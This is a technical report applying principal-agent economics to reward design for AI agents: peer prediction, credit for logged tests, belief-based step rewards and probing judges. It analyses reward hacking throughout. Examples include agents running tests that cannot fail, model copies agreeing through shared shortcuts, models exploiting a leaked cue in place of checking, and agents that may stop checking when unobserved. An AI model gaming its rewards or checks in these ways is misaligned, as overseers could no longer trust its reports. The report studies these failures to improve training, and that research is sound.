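The correction makes blind agreement unprofitable but does not rule it out. If the other agent always says "works", a check costs 0.05 and earns nothing. Azrieli shows that when nobody can observe the state, any contract has an equilibrium in which nobody makes an effort. If everyone else's report is unrelated to the truth, an expert who finds out the truth learns nothing about what the others will say, and so has no reason to make the effort.

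How often a model checks at the start of training therefore matters. Suppose copies of one model are compared with each other, and each copy sometimes checks and otherwise says "works". Under the plain bonus, checking earns more than saying "works" only if the other copy checks at least 58 per cent of the time. Below that, training would push the model towards never checking. Under the corrected score, the threshold is about 12 per cent. The correction should help a good deal, but a model that hardly ever checks would need some other reward, or examples of checking, before peer comparison could train it to check more.

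### What additional experts cost

Azrieli works out the cheapest contract for a group of experts who each choose how much effort to make. More effort gives an expert a better chance of learning which of two states is true. This contract pays an expert only if all the experts report the same thing.

In one of Azrieli's examples, the two states are equally likely, and each of two experts makes an effort that costs him 0.625 and gives him a 75 per cent chance of being right. The contract pays each of them 10 if they agree and nothing if they don't. They agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so each receives 6.25 on average and keeps 5.625 after his costs. By Azrieli's formula, the principal would need to pay each expert only 3.75 if she could observe the state. The experts could also earn 10 each with no effort by agreeing in advance to give the same answer.

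Azrieli discourages this by adding a third message. One expert can use it to earn slightly more than 10 when his colleague says "black", and the other can do the same when his colleague says "white". If both experts always say "black", or both always say "white", one of them gains by switching to the third message. The best equilibrium without effort then pays each expert about 5, which is less than honest work pays. The change costs the principal almost nothing.

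He also finds that a few good experts are better than many careless ones. If even the first bit of effort has a positive cost, the principal must pay each expert at least a minimum amount, however little the expert does. In one example this minimum is 0.5, while two experts who find out the truth for certain cost 3 in total. Hiring more than six experts would therefore cost more than 3 and could not give the principal more information. Unequal effort is also more informative than equal effort. Two experts who are right 7/8 and 5/8 of the time are more useful for any decision than two who are each right 3/4 of the time, who are in turn more useful than three who are each right 2/3 of the time.

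A reward designer doesn't mind the experts' surplus, but she does pay for each extra agent's computation, so the result about unequal effort may be more useful to her than the one about pay. If accuracy rises in proportion to the test budget and the agents' errors are independent, she would learn more from one agent with a large budget and one with a small budget than from two with medium budgets.

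### Copies of one model

Azrieli assumes that experts' mistakes are independent given the true state. Copies of one AI model probably make correlated mistakes, because they have the same training and tend to overlook the same things. Their agreement is then weaker evidence that they are right.

Suppose two agents each judge nine in ten working patches correctly, and nine in ten patches that don't work. If their errors are independent, they agree 82 per cent of the time, and their corrected score is about 0.27. If they always make the same errors, they agree every time and score about 0.45, while two agents that are never wrong score only 0.42. Subtracting agreement across tasks doesn't remove the advantage of shared errors, because the agents make them on the same patches.

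The last row of the table above shows a worse case, in which two agents judge patches by length. If half of all patches are short and length is unrelated to whether a patch works, the agents score 0.5 without checking anything. Human experts would have to agree on such a rule, and Azrieli points out that coordinating is hard for experts who cannot communicate. Copies of a model share their parameters, so an update that makes one copy rely on length makes them all rely on it. They are likely to use something less obvious than length, such as how confident the comments in the code sound.

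Shared blind spots can also discourage an agent from reporting what it found. Suppose an agent runs a laborious test and discovers a fault that another copy, which only reads the code, would miss nine times in ten. The agent expects the other copy to say "works", so it will usually earn more by saying "works" itself. Azrieli cites Prendergast (1993) on experts who try to predict each other's answers in this way. In Prendergast's model each expert has a noisy idea of what the others know, and a copy of an AI model is unusually well placed to guess what another copy will say.

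Some evidence suggests that peer prediction can rank language models by quality. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scored answers from Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using the smaller Mistral-7B as the only expert. Across 85 domains, larger models received higher average scores, and scores correlated positively with accuracy at the domain level. In theory, the method should work only on models trained with the peer prediction reward. But such training seemed to change standard models like Llama very little, so the paper suggests that the method may also work on models without that training.

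The correlation with accuracy suggests that the scores reflect more than shared habits, even though the three models belong to one family. However, the experiment used peer prediction only to score the models, not to train them. A model trained on these scores for long enough might learn a shared rule like the one about length. The experiment also did not test whether the reward would lead a model to carry out a check that takes a lot of effort.

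Occasional audits could show a designer whether her agents agree because they are right or because they make the same errors. In an audit of 200 patches, two agents that are each right nine times in ten would both be wrong on about 2 patches if their errors were independent, and on about 20 if their errors were always the same. That difference is easy to detect. If the agents do share errors, the designer could replace one with a model from another family or give it different tools.

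## Paying for the visible act of checking

Since a log can record an AI agent's tool calls, a designer could reward the agent for running a test, whatever it reports afterward. This works well if the logged act is what she wants. Usually, though, she wants the information the act is supposed to produce, and the log may not show whether it produced any.

### When a log solves the problem

In the patch example, if the log shows that the agent ran the check, the grader can credit the agent with some or all of the 0.05 it loses by checking. With the quadratic rule scaled to one fifth, the gain from checking is 0.042, so a credit of 0.008 for a logged check is enough to make checking worthwhile. If the credit covers the whole 0.05, the scoring rule only has to keep the agent honest, so a very small one is enough.

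Under Holmström's informativeness principle, from 1979, a principal who already pays by results should also base pay on a record like this exactly when it is evidence about the agent's effort beyond what the results provide. Holmström's agent dislikes risk, and better evidence lets the principal make his pay depend less on luck. For a reward designer, the benefit is that a model can learn much faster from a credit for a logged check than from the reward for an accurate report, because the credit is the same in every attempt that checks, while the reward varies a lot.

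A logged test is evidence of effort only if the agent chose to run it. If the training environment runs the test automatically after every patch, the entry appears in every log, however little effort the agent made. Giving credit for logged tests can also make the log less informative. When only careful agents run tests, a logged test is a good sign of care, but once every logged test earns credit, careless agents will run tests too.

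### Tests that cannot fail

Suppose the agent can run a real test or an empty one. The real test shows whether the patch works and lowers the agent's payoff by 0.05. The empty test passes whether or not the patch works and lowers the payoff by 0.01. The designer gives a credit of 0.06 for a logged test, at most once per patch. The agent cannot repair the patch.

| Reward apart from the credit | No test | Empty test | Real test |
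|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, ignoring the report | 0.70 | **0.75** | 0.71 |
| One fifth of quadratic | 0.158 | 0.208 | **0.210** |
| Quadratic | 0.79 | 0.84 | **1.01** |

Under pass/fail, the credit makes the agent run an empty test, one that cannot fail. A real test earns the same credit, so the credit doesn't affect which test the agent prefers. The agent prefers the real test if its gain under the scoring rule is larger than its extra cost, which is 0.04. One fifth of the quadratic rule gives a gain of 0.042, which is just enough. The credit therefore helps a little, because the scoring rule now has to cover only that extra cost instead of the full cost of a real test.

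If the designer gives the credit for every run, each empty test earns a net 0.05, and twenty of them earn as much as a working patch. The credit also cancels the charge meant to discourage redundant calls.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to repair software faults that were far too hard for it. The model earned reward for running tests and making edits, and lost reward for repeating failed commands or editing without testing. By the end of two training runs, it ran 7.6 and 12.9 tests per attempt, several times as many as at the start, but it still repaired essentially nothing. When the reward depended only on success, its behaviour hardly changed, because every attempt failed. Li and Shi acknowledge that some of the increase in testing was bound to happen, since they rewarded it. The result shows that testing can increase severalfold with no improvement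 in the work. The tests themselves may still have been good, because a weak model can run a good test and be unable to use the result. The evidence comes from only two runs, and according to the paper's acknowledgements, a coding agent ran the experiments and did the writing.

The same method worked better for forbidding actions. On tasks done by typing commands into a real computer system, a penalty for destructive commands reduced them from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, with no clear change in the success rate. Here the designer cares about the command itself, so the agent cannot satisfy her by merely appearing to comply. Li and Shi also warn against rewarding general good habits, such as reading a file before changing it, because a model that has mastered the task tends to overdo them.

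### Effort moves to what the grader measures

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. If the parts compete for the worker's time, a bonus for the measured ones draws effort away from the others, as with teachers paid by test scores. A weak incentive can therefore be better than a strong one. It is much easier to count a coding agent's tests than to measure how much it thought about what might be wrong.

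Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI agents. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work. The designer values quality i at wᵢ. The grader measures only some of the qualities, and rewards those at rᵢ. The agent behaves as if it gave the qualities these weights:

measured: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

unmeasured: (1 − λ)wᵢ

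Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent's behaviour follows the grader instead of the designer's real aims.

Suppose there are two qualities, the number of tests and how searching they are. The designer values them equally, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, so she would like the agent to split its effort evenly. The grader measures only the number of tests. If λ is one half and the grader rewards tests at exactly their value to the designer, the agent gives the two qualities weights of 1 and 0.5. It then spends 80 per cent of its effort on the number of tests, and the designer loses 5 per cent of the achievable value. If the grader rewards tests at three times their value, the agent spends 94 per cent of its effort on their number, and the designer loses 14 per cent.

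Wang and Huang prove that in their model an agent never puts too much effort into an unmeasured quality and generally puts in too little, so the designer always loses something. They conclude that reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designer wants) is inevitable. But much of this conclusion follows directly from their assumptions that some qualities go unmeasured, that the agent responds to the grader, and that effort on one quality does nothing for another. They accept that the distortion shrinks if the same effort improves both measured and unmeasured qualities, as careful thought about a fault might. They also assume the agent's total effort is fixed, so a bonus can only shift effort between qualities, whereas a real bonus for testing might make an agent do more work in total. The paper has no experiments.

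Their second result is about agents with many tools. They assume that pairs of tools create new qualities to measure, such as whether one tool's output is suitable input for the other, and that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so under these assumptions the share of qualities the grader measures falls towards zero as tools are added.

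Wang and Huang also claim that the distortion then grows without limit, but this does not follow. Their proof relies on a link between coverage and distortion that the first result doesn't establish, and the link can fail in their own model. Suppose the work has 100 equally valuable qualities, the grader rewards each quality it measures at its true value, and the example's other assumptions are unchanged. If the grader measures 50 qualities, the designer loses 5 per cent of the achievable value. If it measures 10, she loses 3.5 per cent, and if it measures only one, 0.5 per cent, because one quality can't draw much effort away from the other 99. (With λ at 0.9, the loss rises at first and then falls.) They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start to degrade the evaluation itself.

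### Rewarding each step by the evidence so far

A designer can also base the reward on what the agent's actions have revealed. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls its version reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB). In one of the paper's tasks, an agent must find a red cylinder hidden under one of four cups. It has lifted cup 1, which hid a green cylinder, and cup 3, which was empty, so the red cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. The agent can now lift another cup or answer.

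Under an outcome reward, answering "cup 4" earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. Under RLVB, it earns −7.42 whether or not the cylinder is there, while lifting cup 2 or cup 4 earns about 0. An agent that calculated its expected reward would lift a cup under either rule, since it could then answer correctly one step later. But an outcome reward reinforces each lucky guess as it happens, so training may miss the best behaviour, as the next section discusses.

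A simulator computes the RLVB reward at every step. It starts with a probability for each possible answer and eliminates the answers that the agent's observations rule out, which leaves the exact posterior. A program that Sin and colleagues call the teacher then looks ahead from that posterior. It scores an answer by the logarithm of its chance of being right, adjusted for delay and for how accurately this agent usually answers, and scores a further step by the average value of the positions it could lead to. The teacher converts these scores into a probability for every possible action, higher for better actions, and the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the action it chose. A reward of −7.42 for answering "cup 4" means that the teacher gives that action a probability of about six in 10,000. Training samples several possible turns from the same point in an episode and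 makes the ones with higher rewards more likely.

Sin and colleagues used HiddenGames, a set of seven tasks that includes the cups, to train three open models that take both images and text. Two of the models have 4 billion parameters and one has 8 billion. They tested the models on new games of the same kinds and on two benchmarks not used in training. In Pro-Worlds, the agent sees a large picture through a small window, which it can move up to 35 times before choosing among eight or ten answers. In RoboQuest, it searches and tests objects in simulated kitchens.

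The table gives averages over the three models. PPO is an older training method that uses a second model to estimate future reward. In the fourth row, a language model that knows the hidden answer also scores whether the agent's stated beliefs are true.

| Training | Accuracy: HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest | Answered with sufficient evidence: HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
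| None | 24.7% | 17.4% | 34.7% | 8% | 0.4% | 36% |
| GRPO, outcome only | 26.8% | 15.1% | 32.0% | | | |
| PPO, outcome only | 24.4% | 12.9% | 24.2% | | | |
| PPO, outcome and judge | 30.9% | 20.4% | 49.1% | 20% | 3% | 57% |
| RLVB | 38.6% | 30.2% | 59.3% | 51% | 12% | 74% |

Evidence counts as sufficient when the posterior probability of the leading answer is at least 0.95. The posterior can't be computed in RoboQuest, so evidence there counts as sufficient when the agent has met all of the task's evidence requirements.

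RLVB improved on the untrained model in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 17.1 percentage points. Training on the outcome alone made the models worse, by an average of 1.0 point with GRPO and 5.1 points with PPO. But the reward was not the only difference, because RLVB also compares several alternatives at each point of an episode and lets the teacher choose some of the actions early in training.

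### More steps, but not better ones

Almost all of the gain came from waiting longer before answering. Sin and colleagues split the gain into a part due to having more evidence and a part due to answering more accurately on the same evidence. On HiddenGames, having more evidence added 26.7 points and less accurate answers subtracted 8.5. On RoboQuest, having more evidence added 31.8 points and more accurate answers added 0.3.

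The trained agents did not choose more informative moves than the untrained ones. On Pro-Worlds, only about one move in twenty added any evidence, with or without training. The trained agents made about 32 moves per game and were right 30 per cent of the time, while the teacher, which acts on the exact posterior, solved every game in an average of 14.7 moves.

The size of the rewards probably explains this. Answering too early loses several units of reward, 7.42 in the cups example, whereas a step that reveals nothing typically loses about 0.2, because it only delays the answer. So although RLVB uses the evidence to decide whether the agent should continue, it rewards an empty step almost as much as the best one. In MineSweeper, one of the trained models ended 81 games without an answer, and in 44 of them its last ten turns had added no evidence. When the researchers changed the teacher to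 reject empty steps, the share of steps that added evidence rose from 21.2 to 28.0 per cent on the training tasks for the one model they tried, but hardly changed on the other two benchmarks.

Before each action, the agent also lists the answers it has not ruled out. When the evidence was insufficient and this list contained several answers, untrained models answered anyway 3 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. After RLVB, they did so 0.1 to 2.2 per cent of the time, even though the reward does not depend on the list.

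Adding a reward for an accurate line did not raise accuracy. With that reward alone, one model did no better than its untrained version on HiddenGames and worse on the other two benchmarks. We would expect this from principal-agent theory, because the training compares lines written on the same evidence and so gives no credit for gathering more.

### Why the method needs a simulator

The RLVB reward for naming cup 4 does not depend on where the cylinder really is. The method still needs a simulator that stores the true answer, because the answer determines what the agent sees when it lifts a cup. The simulator also needs the prior and what every action would reveal under every possible answer, so that it can compute the posterior and look ahead.

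The rules of a game supply all this. In the patch example, a designer could supply it for the noisy test by running that test herself on many patches, but she would have no such figures for a new test written by the agent. The improvement on RoboQuest suggests that training the agent where the posterior is known, then using it where it isn't, could partly solve this problem.

However, an agent that waits for sufficient evidence may still misread it. Wrong answers given on sufficient evidence rose from 2–4 per cent of episodes before training to 10–15 per cent after it.

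### A judge that decides when to look

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a grader to decide when to check the work of agents that operate a computer through its screen. A model called the Judge reads the task, the agent's actions and the last few screenshots, and gives a verdict of success, failure or uncertain. If the verdict is uncertain, the Judge lists the missing information and sends a second model, the Probe, to look for it on the live machine, for at most two rounds. Training changes only the Judge. Its reward depends on whether it used the Probe and whether its final verdict matches the true outcome, which a task-specific program determines.

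| Final verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved | −1.0 | −1.0 |

A Judge that is 70 per cent sure of its verdict has an expected reward of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49 if it gives the verdict at once. If it uses the Probe and settles the matter, it receives 0.7. If the Probe finds nothing useful, its expected reward is only 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.40. So at this level of confidence, using the Probe raises the expected reward only if it finds useful information. A probe certain to settle the matter is worth using whenever the Judge is less than about 82 per cent sure.

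A Judge that is less than 4/7 (about 57 per cent) sure of its verdict gains from using the Probe even if it reveals nothing, because doing so reduces the reward for a correct verdict by 0.3 but the penalty for a wrong one by 0.4. At 50 per cent, its expected reward is 0.20 with an empty probe and 0.15 without a probe. A flat deduction of 0.3 for probing would remove this effect without changing the incentive for a probe that reveals the correct verdict. The penalty for a wrong verdict after a probe would then be −1.0. The deduction also applies only once per verdict, so a second round of probing brings no further deduction.

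The trained Judge did learn to look for better evidence. In one case, it had to check whether someone had turned off a setting in a presentation program. Its request named the menu containing the setting, and the Probe found the setting in two steps. An untrained Judge named only the setting, and the Probe searched for nine steps without finding it. In 33 cases where the screenshots left out the decisive fact, 61.9 per cent of the Probe's actions under the trained Judge were aimed at relevant evidence, compared with 47.6 per cent under GPT-5.4, a much larger model with no special training for the job.

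Across desktop, mobile and web tasks, the trained Judge's verdicts were correct 74.1 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4, when shown examples, reached 68.7 per cent and used about twice as many tokens for probing. On the desktop tasks, the Judge's accuracy rose from 73.7 per cent before training to 79.4 per cent after imitating a larger model's successful verdicts, and to 82.0 per cent after reinforcement learning. The reward therefore accounts for less than a third of that improvement. Wang and colleagues varied the training stages, the number of rounds and the size of the Probe, but not the reward schedule, so it is hard to know how much the reward's terms for probing contributed.

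They also used the Judge's verdicts as rewards for training another agent. That agent solved 123 of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts before training and 132 after. When the verdicts came from an untrained Judge, it solved 128. The four-task difference is small but in the expected direction.

### Questions that uncover missing facts

An agent can also gather information by asking the user. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took writing tasks from 25 professional fields and hid the recommended procedure and the requirements for the finished document from the model. The model could ask up to five questions, and a second model, which could see the hidden text, played the user. Each question earned 1 if the answer drew on at least one hidden sentence, and 0 otherwise.

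This rewards information more directly than credit for asking would, because a question about something the user has already said earns nothing. But every hidden sentence counts equally, whether it concerns the document's length or its whole purpose. As Huang and colleagues define the reward, a sentence also still counts as hidden after an answer has revealed it, so a model could ask the same good question five times and receive a reward of 5. Rewarding only sentences that no earlier answer had used would fix this.

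They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and gave its questions and answers to GPT-4o, which wrote the documents. Those documents met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, compared with 50 per cent when the questions came from the untrained model. In 30 comparisons, human judges preferred the trained model's questions 62 per cent of the time and those of o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, 20 per cent of the time. The document score is a somewhat easy test, because the requirements were part of the text that the model was rewarded for uncovering. The human judges did not score the questions against that text.

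### What an empty check earns

The four designs differ in how much they reward a check that reveals nothing and in what the designer needs to know to run them.

| Design | What earns reward | What an empty check earns | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for running tests (Li and Shi) | The act | The full credit | Which calls the agent made |
| RLVB (Sin and colleagues) | Continuing until the evidence is sufficient | Slightly less than the best step | The prior and what each action would reveal |
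| VeriCUA (Wang and colleagues) | A correct verdict, with an adjustment for probing | Less than no check, unless the Judge is close to guessing | The true outcome |
| Reward for questions (Huang and colleagues) | Drawing out a hidden fact | Nothing, unless it repeats a good question | The hidden facts |

The designs that reward information more strictly rely on the designer having the true outcome or the hidden facts during training. For tests that a coding agent writes itself, she can get something similar by running each test on programs she knows to be sound and on others she has deliberately broken. The test's credit could then be its pass rate on the working programs minus its pass rate on the broken ones. A test that passes 69 per cent of working programs and 40 per cent of broken ones would score 0.29, a perfect test 1, and one that passes every program 0. She would still need a scoring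 rule to make the agent report its test results, and an agent might learn to write tests that catch the kinds of fault she plants but miss the kinds it makes.

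## Whether trained models respond to rewards as the theory assumes

So far the agent has always chosen the plan with the highest expected reward. That is a reasonable assumption about an analyst who has read his contract and knows his own costs. A model in training has read no contract, so treating it the same way requires an argument:

1. Training raises the model's expected reward.
2. Under the reward rule, the plan with the highest expected reward includes the check.
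3. Therefore the trained model will run the check.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because training can keep raising expected reward without ever reaching the plan that maximizes it.

### What the agent has to know

In principal-agent theory, an agent chooses according to what he believes, so a false belief can make him respond badly to a good contract. Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, study a principal who knows how the environment works and hires an agent who is wrong about it. She has to write the contract to suit his beliefs instead of the facts. In small simulated problems, she promised this agent more than she would have promised a well-informed one but ended up paying less, because he overestimated what he would collect.

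The patch agent could make a similar mistake. Under the quadratic rule, the gain from a perfect check is p(1 − p). Suppose the agent believes 95 per cent of its patches work, when only 70 per cent do. It will calculate the gain as 0.0475 and decline to give up 0.05 for the check. Its unchecked reports of 0.95 will then earn about 0.73 on average, when checking would have earned it 0.95 after subtracting the 0.05.

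Trial and error could correct this, because the update depends on the rewards that attempts received, not on what the model expected. If the overconfident model happened to check in some attempts, those attempts would score about 0.22 higher on average. The model can therefore learn to check without knowing the rule, as long as some of its attempts include the check.

### Checks that the model never tries

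If the model runs the check in 1 per cent of its attempts, about 92 per cent of GRPO's groups of eight (0.99⁸) contain no check to reinforce. If all eight attempts in such a group also report a probability of 0.7, they receive the same reward, and the group has no effect on the model.

About 7.5 per cent of groups contain exactly one check. If the other seven attempts honestly report 0.7, the attempt that checked receives 0.95, while the others receive 0.91 if the patch works and 0.51 if it fails. The update therefore favours checking in either case, but few groups produce such an update. If the model checked only once in 10,000 attempts, a run of 10,000 groups would contain about eight checks.

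A low starting rate also makes learning slow. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability e of checking through the usual S-shaped curve, e = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), and training adjusts θ in proportion to its effect on expected reward. If checking earns Δ more than skipping, after its cost, then

speed at which e rises = constant × Δ × [e(1 − e)]²

One factor of e(1 − e) arises because θ has little effect on expected reward when the model hardly ever checks. The other arises because a given change in θ then changes e very little. By this formula, raising the checking rate from 1 to 10 per cent takes about seven times as long as raising it from 10 to 50 per cent. A model that starts at 0.1 per cent takes more than nine times as long to reach 50 per cent as one that starts at 1 per cent. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes these speeds (and can even reverse the direction, as an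 earlier section showed), but it cannot reinforce checking if no attempt includes a check.

Groups can also lack a signal because the task is too hard or too easy. Under pass/fail grading, if a model succeeds one time in twenty, or nineteen times in twenty, all eight attempts get the same score in 66 per cent of groups. If it succeeds half the time, this happens in fewer than one group in a hundred.

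### Learners that try everything

Learning algorithms can come close to what economic theory predicts when they are sure to try every option. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) tests this using the example of a professor who writes recommendation letters. One student in three is strong. The recruiter gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 whenever the recruiter hires anyone. In theory, the professor should recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones. The recruiter then breaks even on average by hiring recommended students and hires them all, so two thirds of all students get jobs.

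In each of 100 trials, simple learning algorithms played both roles for 200,000 rounds. The professor's algorithm mostly settled on recommending every strong student and 45 per cent of the weak ones, or on the same policy with the meanings of the two letters swapped. In theory the professor should recommend half of the weak students, but that leaves the recruiter indifferent, and a learning algorithm may not break the tie in the professor's favour. The professor therefore does better by recommending slightly fewer, which leaves the recruiter a small profit. The professor's average reward was 0.54, about four fifths of the theoretical maximum.

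In a second experiment, an adviser that could see a whole grid guided a collector that could see only part of it, and charged a share of what the collector gathered, in multiples of 20 per cent. When both sought the same objects and the collector could see about half the grid, it earned 11.7 on its own and 53.7 with free advice. The highest charge it should accept was therefore 60 per cent, which would leave it about 21, since 80 per cent would leave it only about 11. The adviser did learn to charge about 60 per cent when their interests were reasonably close.

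None of these learners was a language model. The adviser had 36 offers to choose from and began by picking among them at random, so it tried them all. A language model in training has no such list and mostly samples what it already tends to do.

### Checks that the model cannot use

Even a model that tries the check may learn to avoid it, because checking doesn't increase its reward until it can use the result. Suppose the model runs the perfect check but reports what it found only a fraction u of the time, and otherwise reports 0.7 as before. Under the quadratic rule, it gains 0.21 × u from checking, which covers the cost of 0.05 only if u is at least 0.24. If it uses the result one time in five, training will reduce its checking, even though the best plan available is to check and use the result.

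In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a game in which gathering information and using it are separate steps. Each of two agents picks from a list of options with visible values. One option on each list is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent that queries for this information loses 0.10 and the chance to earn 0.35 on a question of its own, but it can then post a warning. The team succeeds only if both agents choose their best safe option.

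Many small models could do one step but not the others. Gemma-2-2B made the query 78 per cent of the time but conveyed the information only 9 per cent of the time, and its team never succeeded. Qwen3-0.6B hardly ever made the query at first. Malenfant raised its query rate to 75 per cent by training it on scripted examples, but its team still succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

SmolLM3-3B queried in about 5 per cent of cases before training. Training on scripted examples raised its team's success rate from 0.9 to 64.7 per cent, while reinforcement learning alone left it near where it started. Reinforcement learning after the examples kept the average at 64.7 per cent and made results much more consistent across training runs. A lack of exploration would explain this pattern, but the experiment does not test that explanation cleanly, because Malenfant's reinforcement learning rewarded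 well-formed explanations and actions that matched a target rather than the game's payoffs. The experiment therefore shows little about whether the model would have responded to those payoffs.

A designer can avoid part of the problem by training the steps separately. Malenfant does something like this with CREDIT, a method for improving prompts. It first works on the decision to query, while scripted steps ensure that the warning gets through and has an effect. It then works on the warning and the final choice before removing the scripts. With the patch agent, a designer could first supply test results and reward accurate reports, and only later let the model decide whether to run the test.

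### When the answer leaks

The second premise, that the best plan includes the check, can also be false without the designer noticing. In the standard version of Malenfant's game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. A learner could not see this pattern in a single episode but could discover it over many.

Malenfant used a program called GEPA to rewrite the instructions given to a model, Muse Spark 1.1, and keep the versions that scored well. The success rate of the model's team rose from 22 to 100 per cent, while its query rate fell from 51 to 0.3 per cent. The new instructions were to avoid the option with the highest value and take the next one. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant broke the link between value and safety, and to zero when he reversed it. With its original instructions, the model succeeded 89 per cent of the time when the link was broken and 100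 per cent when it was reversed.

An economist would say the agent is still responding to incentives, because once it can predict the hidden fact, querying only lowers its reward. The same would happen to a coding agent if all the faulty patches in its training tasks came from one generator with a recognisable style. The designer would calculate the gain from querying at a prior of 0.7, but the agent's own prior on each patch would be close to 0 or 1.

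CREDIT prevents this by training on sets of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options. Muse and Claude Opus 4.8 then made the query every time in all three versions of the game. In the reversed version, the highest-valued option is always safe, so an agent that picks it needs no warning. Opus kept querying there although none of its queries improved the result. It had no way to detect that the link had changed, and its instructions suited the cases they were written for. Similarly, a policy fixed by training may suit the training conditions but keep running checks, or keep skipping them, after those conditions have changed.

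### Whether reward becomes a goal

A trained model may not want reward, although comparing it to a paid analyst may suggest that it does. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, doubts that training will produce reward optimizers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever patterns of thought led to the high-scoring attempts, and the model need not come to value reward itself. In 2023 he added that the post is about policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the environment, such as PPO. GRPO belongs to the same family.

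Critics reply that the training algorithm selects for high reward, whatever the model represents internally. Some add that language models must be pursuing reward because they exploit flaws in their graders. This second argument is weaker, since a model could have learned to edit test files because training rewarded those edits, without aiming for a high score.

The predictions in this report mostly hold despite Turner's objection, because they concern what a model does under the rule that trained it. The dispute matters more when the rule or the grader changes. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, each of the rival accounts describes a motivation that would lead to high-scoring behaviour in training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "motivation" to mean a description that helps predict a model's decisions, not a mechanism inside the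 model. A model that has learned to check patches might have a habit of running tests, a preference for accurate reports, or a tendency to do whatever it expects to score well. All three would earn the same reward in training, but if the model later believed that nobody was scoring it, only the third would give it a reason to stop checking.

Nobody has settled which of these training tends to produce. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because thinking about the grader could help on any task, while a habit of running tests helps only on coding tasks. It supports this hypothesis with a mathematical toy model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple, but argues that the same assumptions make several related goals plausible too.

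Some evidence suggests that training on payoffs changes more than the trained behaviour. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own winnings in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and it also made more selfish choices in other tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. The result does not show whether a selfish habit spread or the model acquired a new goal. OpenAI has since worked on directly measuring reward-seeking, which it defines as pursuing what the grader rewards instead of what the designers intended. A designer could run a simple test by telling the patch agent that nobody will grade its report and seeing whether it still runs the check.

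### Payments described in a prompt

Unlike a reward in training, a bonus mentioned in a prompt does not change the model's parameters, and usually nobody pays it. If the model responds to the bonus, it is responding to text, perhaps because it has learned to follow stated objectives or because people in its training data work harder for money.

Early experiments did not test whether trained models respond to rewards as the theory assumes. In *Of Models and Tin Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) sent 960 prompts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, casting the model as a shopping assistant that served two parties with conflicting wishes. In one scenario, the customer wanted an electric car, but the assistant also represented an oil company. Both models sometimes overrode the wishes of someone they were supposed to serve. GPT-3.5's choices depended more on who would see its explanation, while GPT-4 was more rigid.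 They suggested that users, who cannot retrain a model, might influence it through incentives like a salesperson's bonus, but left that to future work.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) comes close to testing whether trained models respond to rewards as the theory assumes. Two language models worked on 60 tasks under each of four conditions, for a total of 240 runs. Half of the prompts said that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. With a small model and a fixed budget, the success rate was 90 per cent with the neutral prompt and 87 per cent with the bonus prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). With a larger model, a bigger budget and a second try after a failure, the success rate was 100 per cent with either prompt.

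This is weak evidence that mentioning bonuses has no effect. Three of the four kinds of task were so easy that success was at or near 100 per cent whatever the prompt, so only the 15 scheduling tasks could show a difference. The prompt also named no amount and offered no choice between an action that takes more effort and one that takes less.

Su proposes a general measure called incentive elasticity. The experimenter changes one feature of the agent's situation, such as its bonus or budget, and holds the rest fixed. The elasticity is the percentage change in the return on the agent's work (the value it delivers divided by its cost) for each one per cent change in that feature. In a simulation, the elasticity for the bonus was 0.04, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Su programmed the simulated agent's response, so this result is not evidence about language models.

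The measure also mixes the agent's choices with other effects. Taking away most of the simulated agent's permissions cut the return by 75 per cent, but an agent that lacks permission to do a task will fail at it however it responds to incentives. To find out whether a model responds to the charge for a check, a designer should measure how often it checks. Even then, a model that responds to incentives can show a low elasticity. Under the quadratic rule, a calculating agent runs a perfect check at any charge below 0.21 and never above it, so doubling the charge from 0.05 to 0.10 would not change how often it checks.

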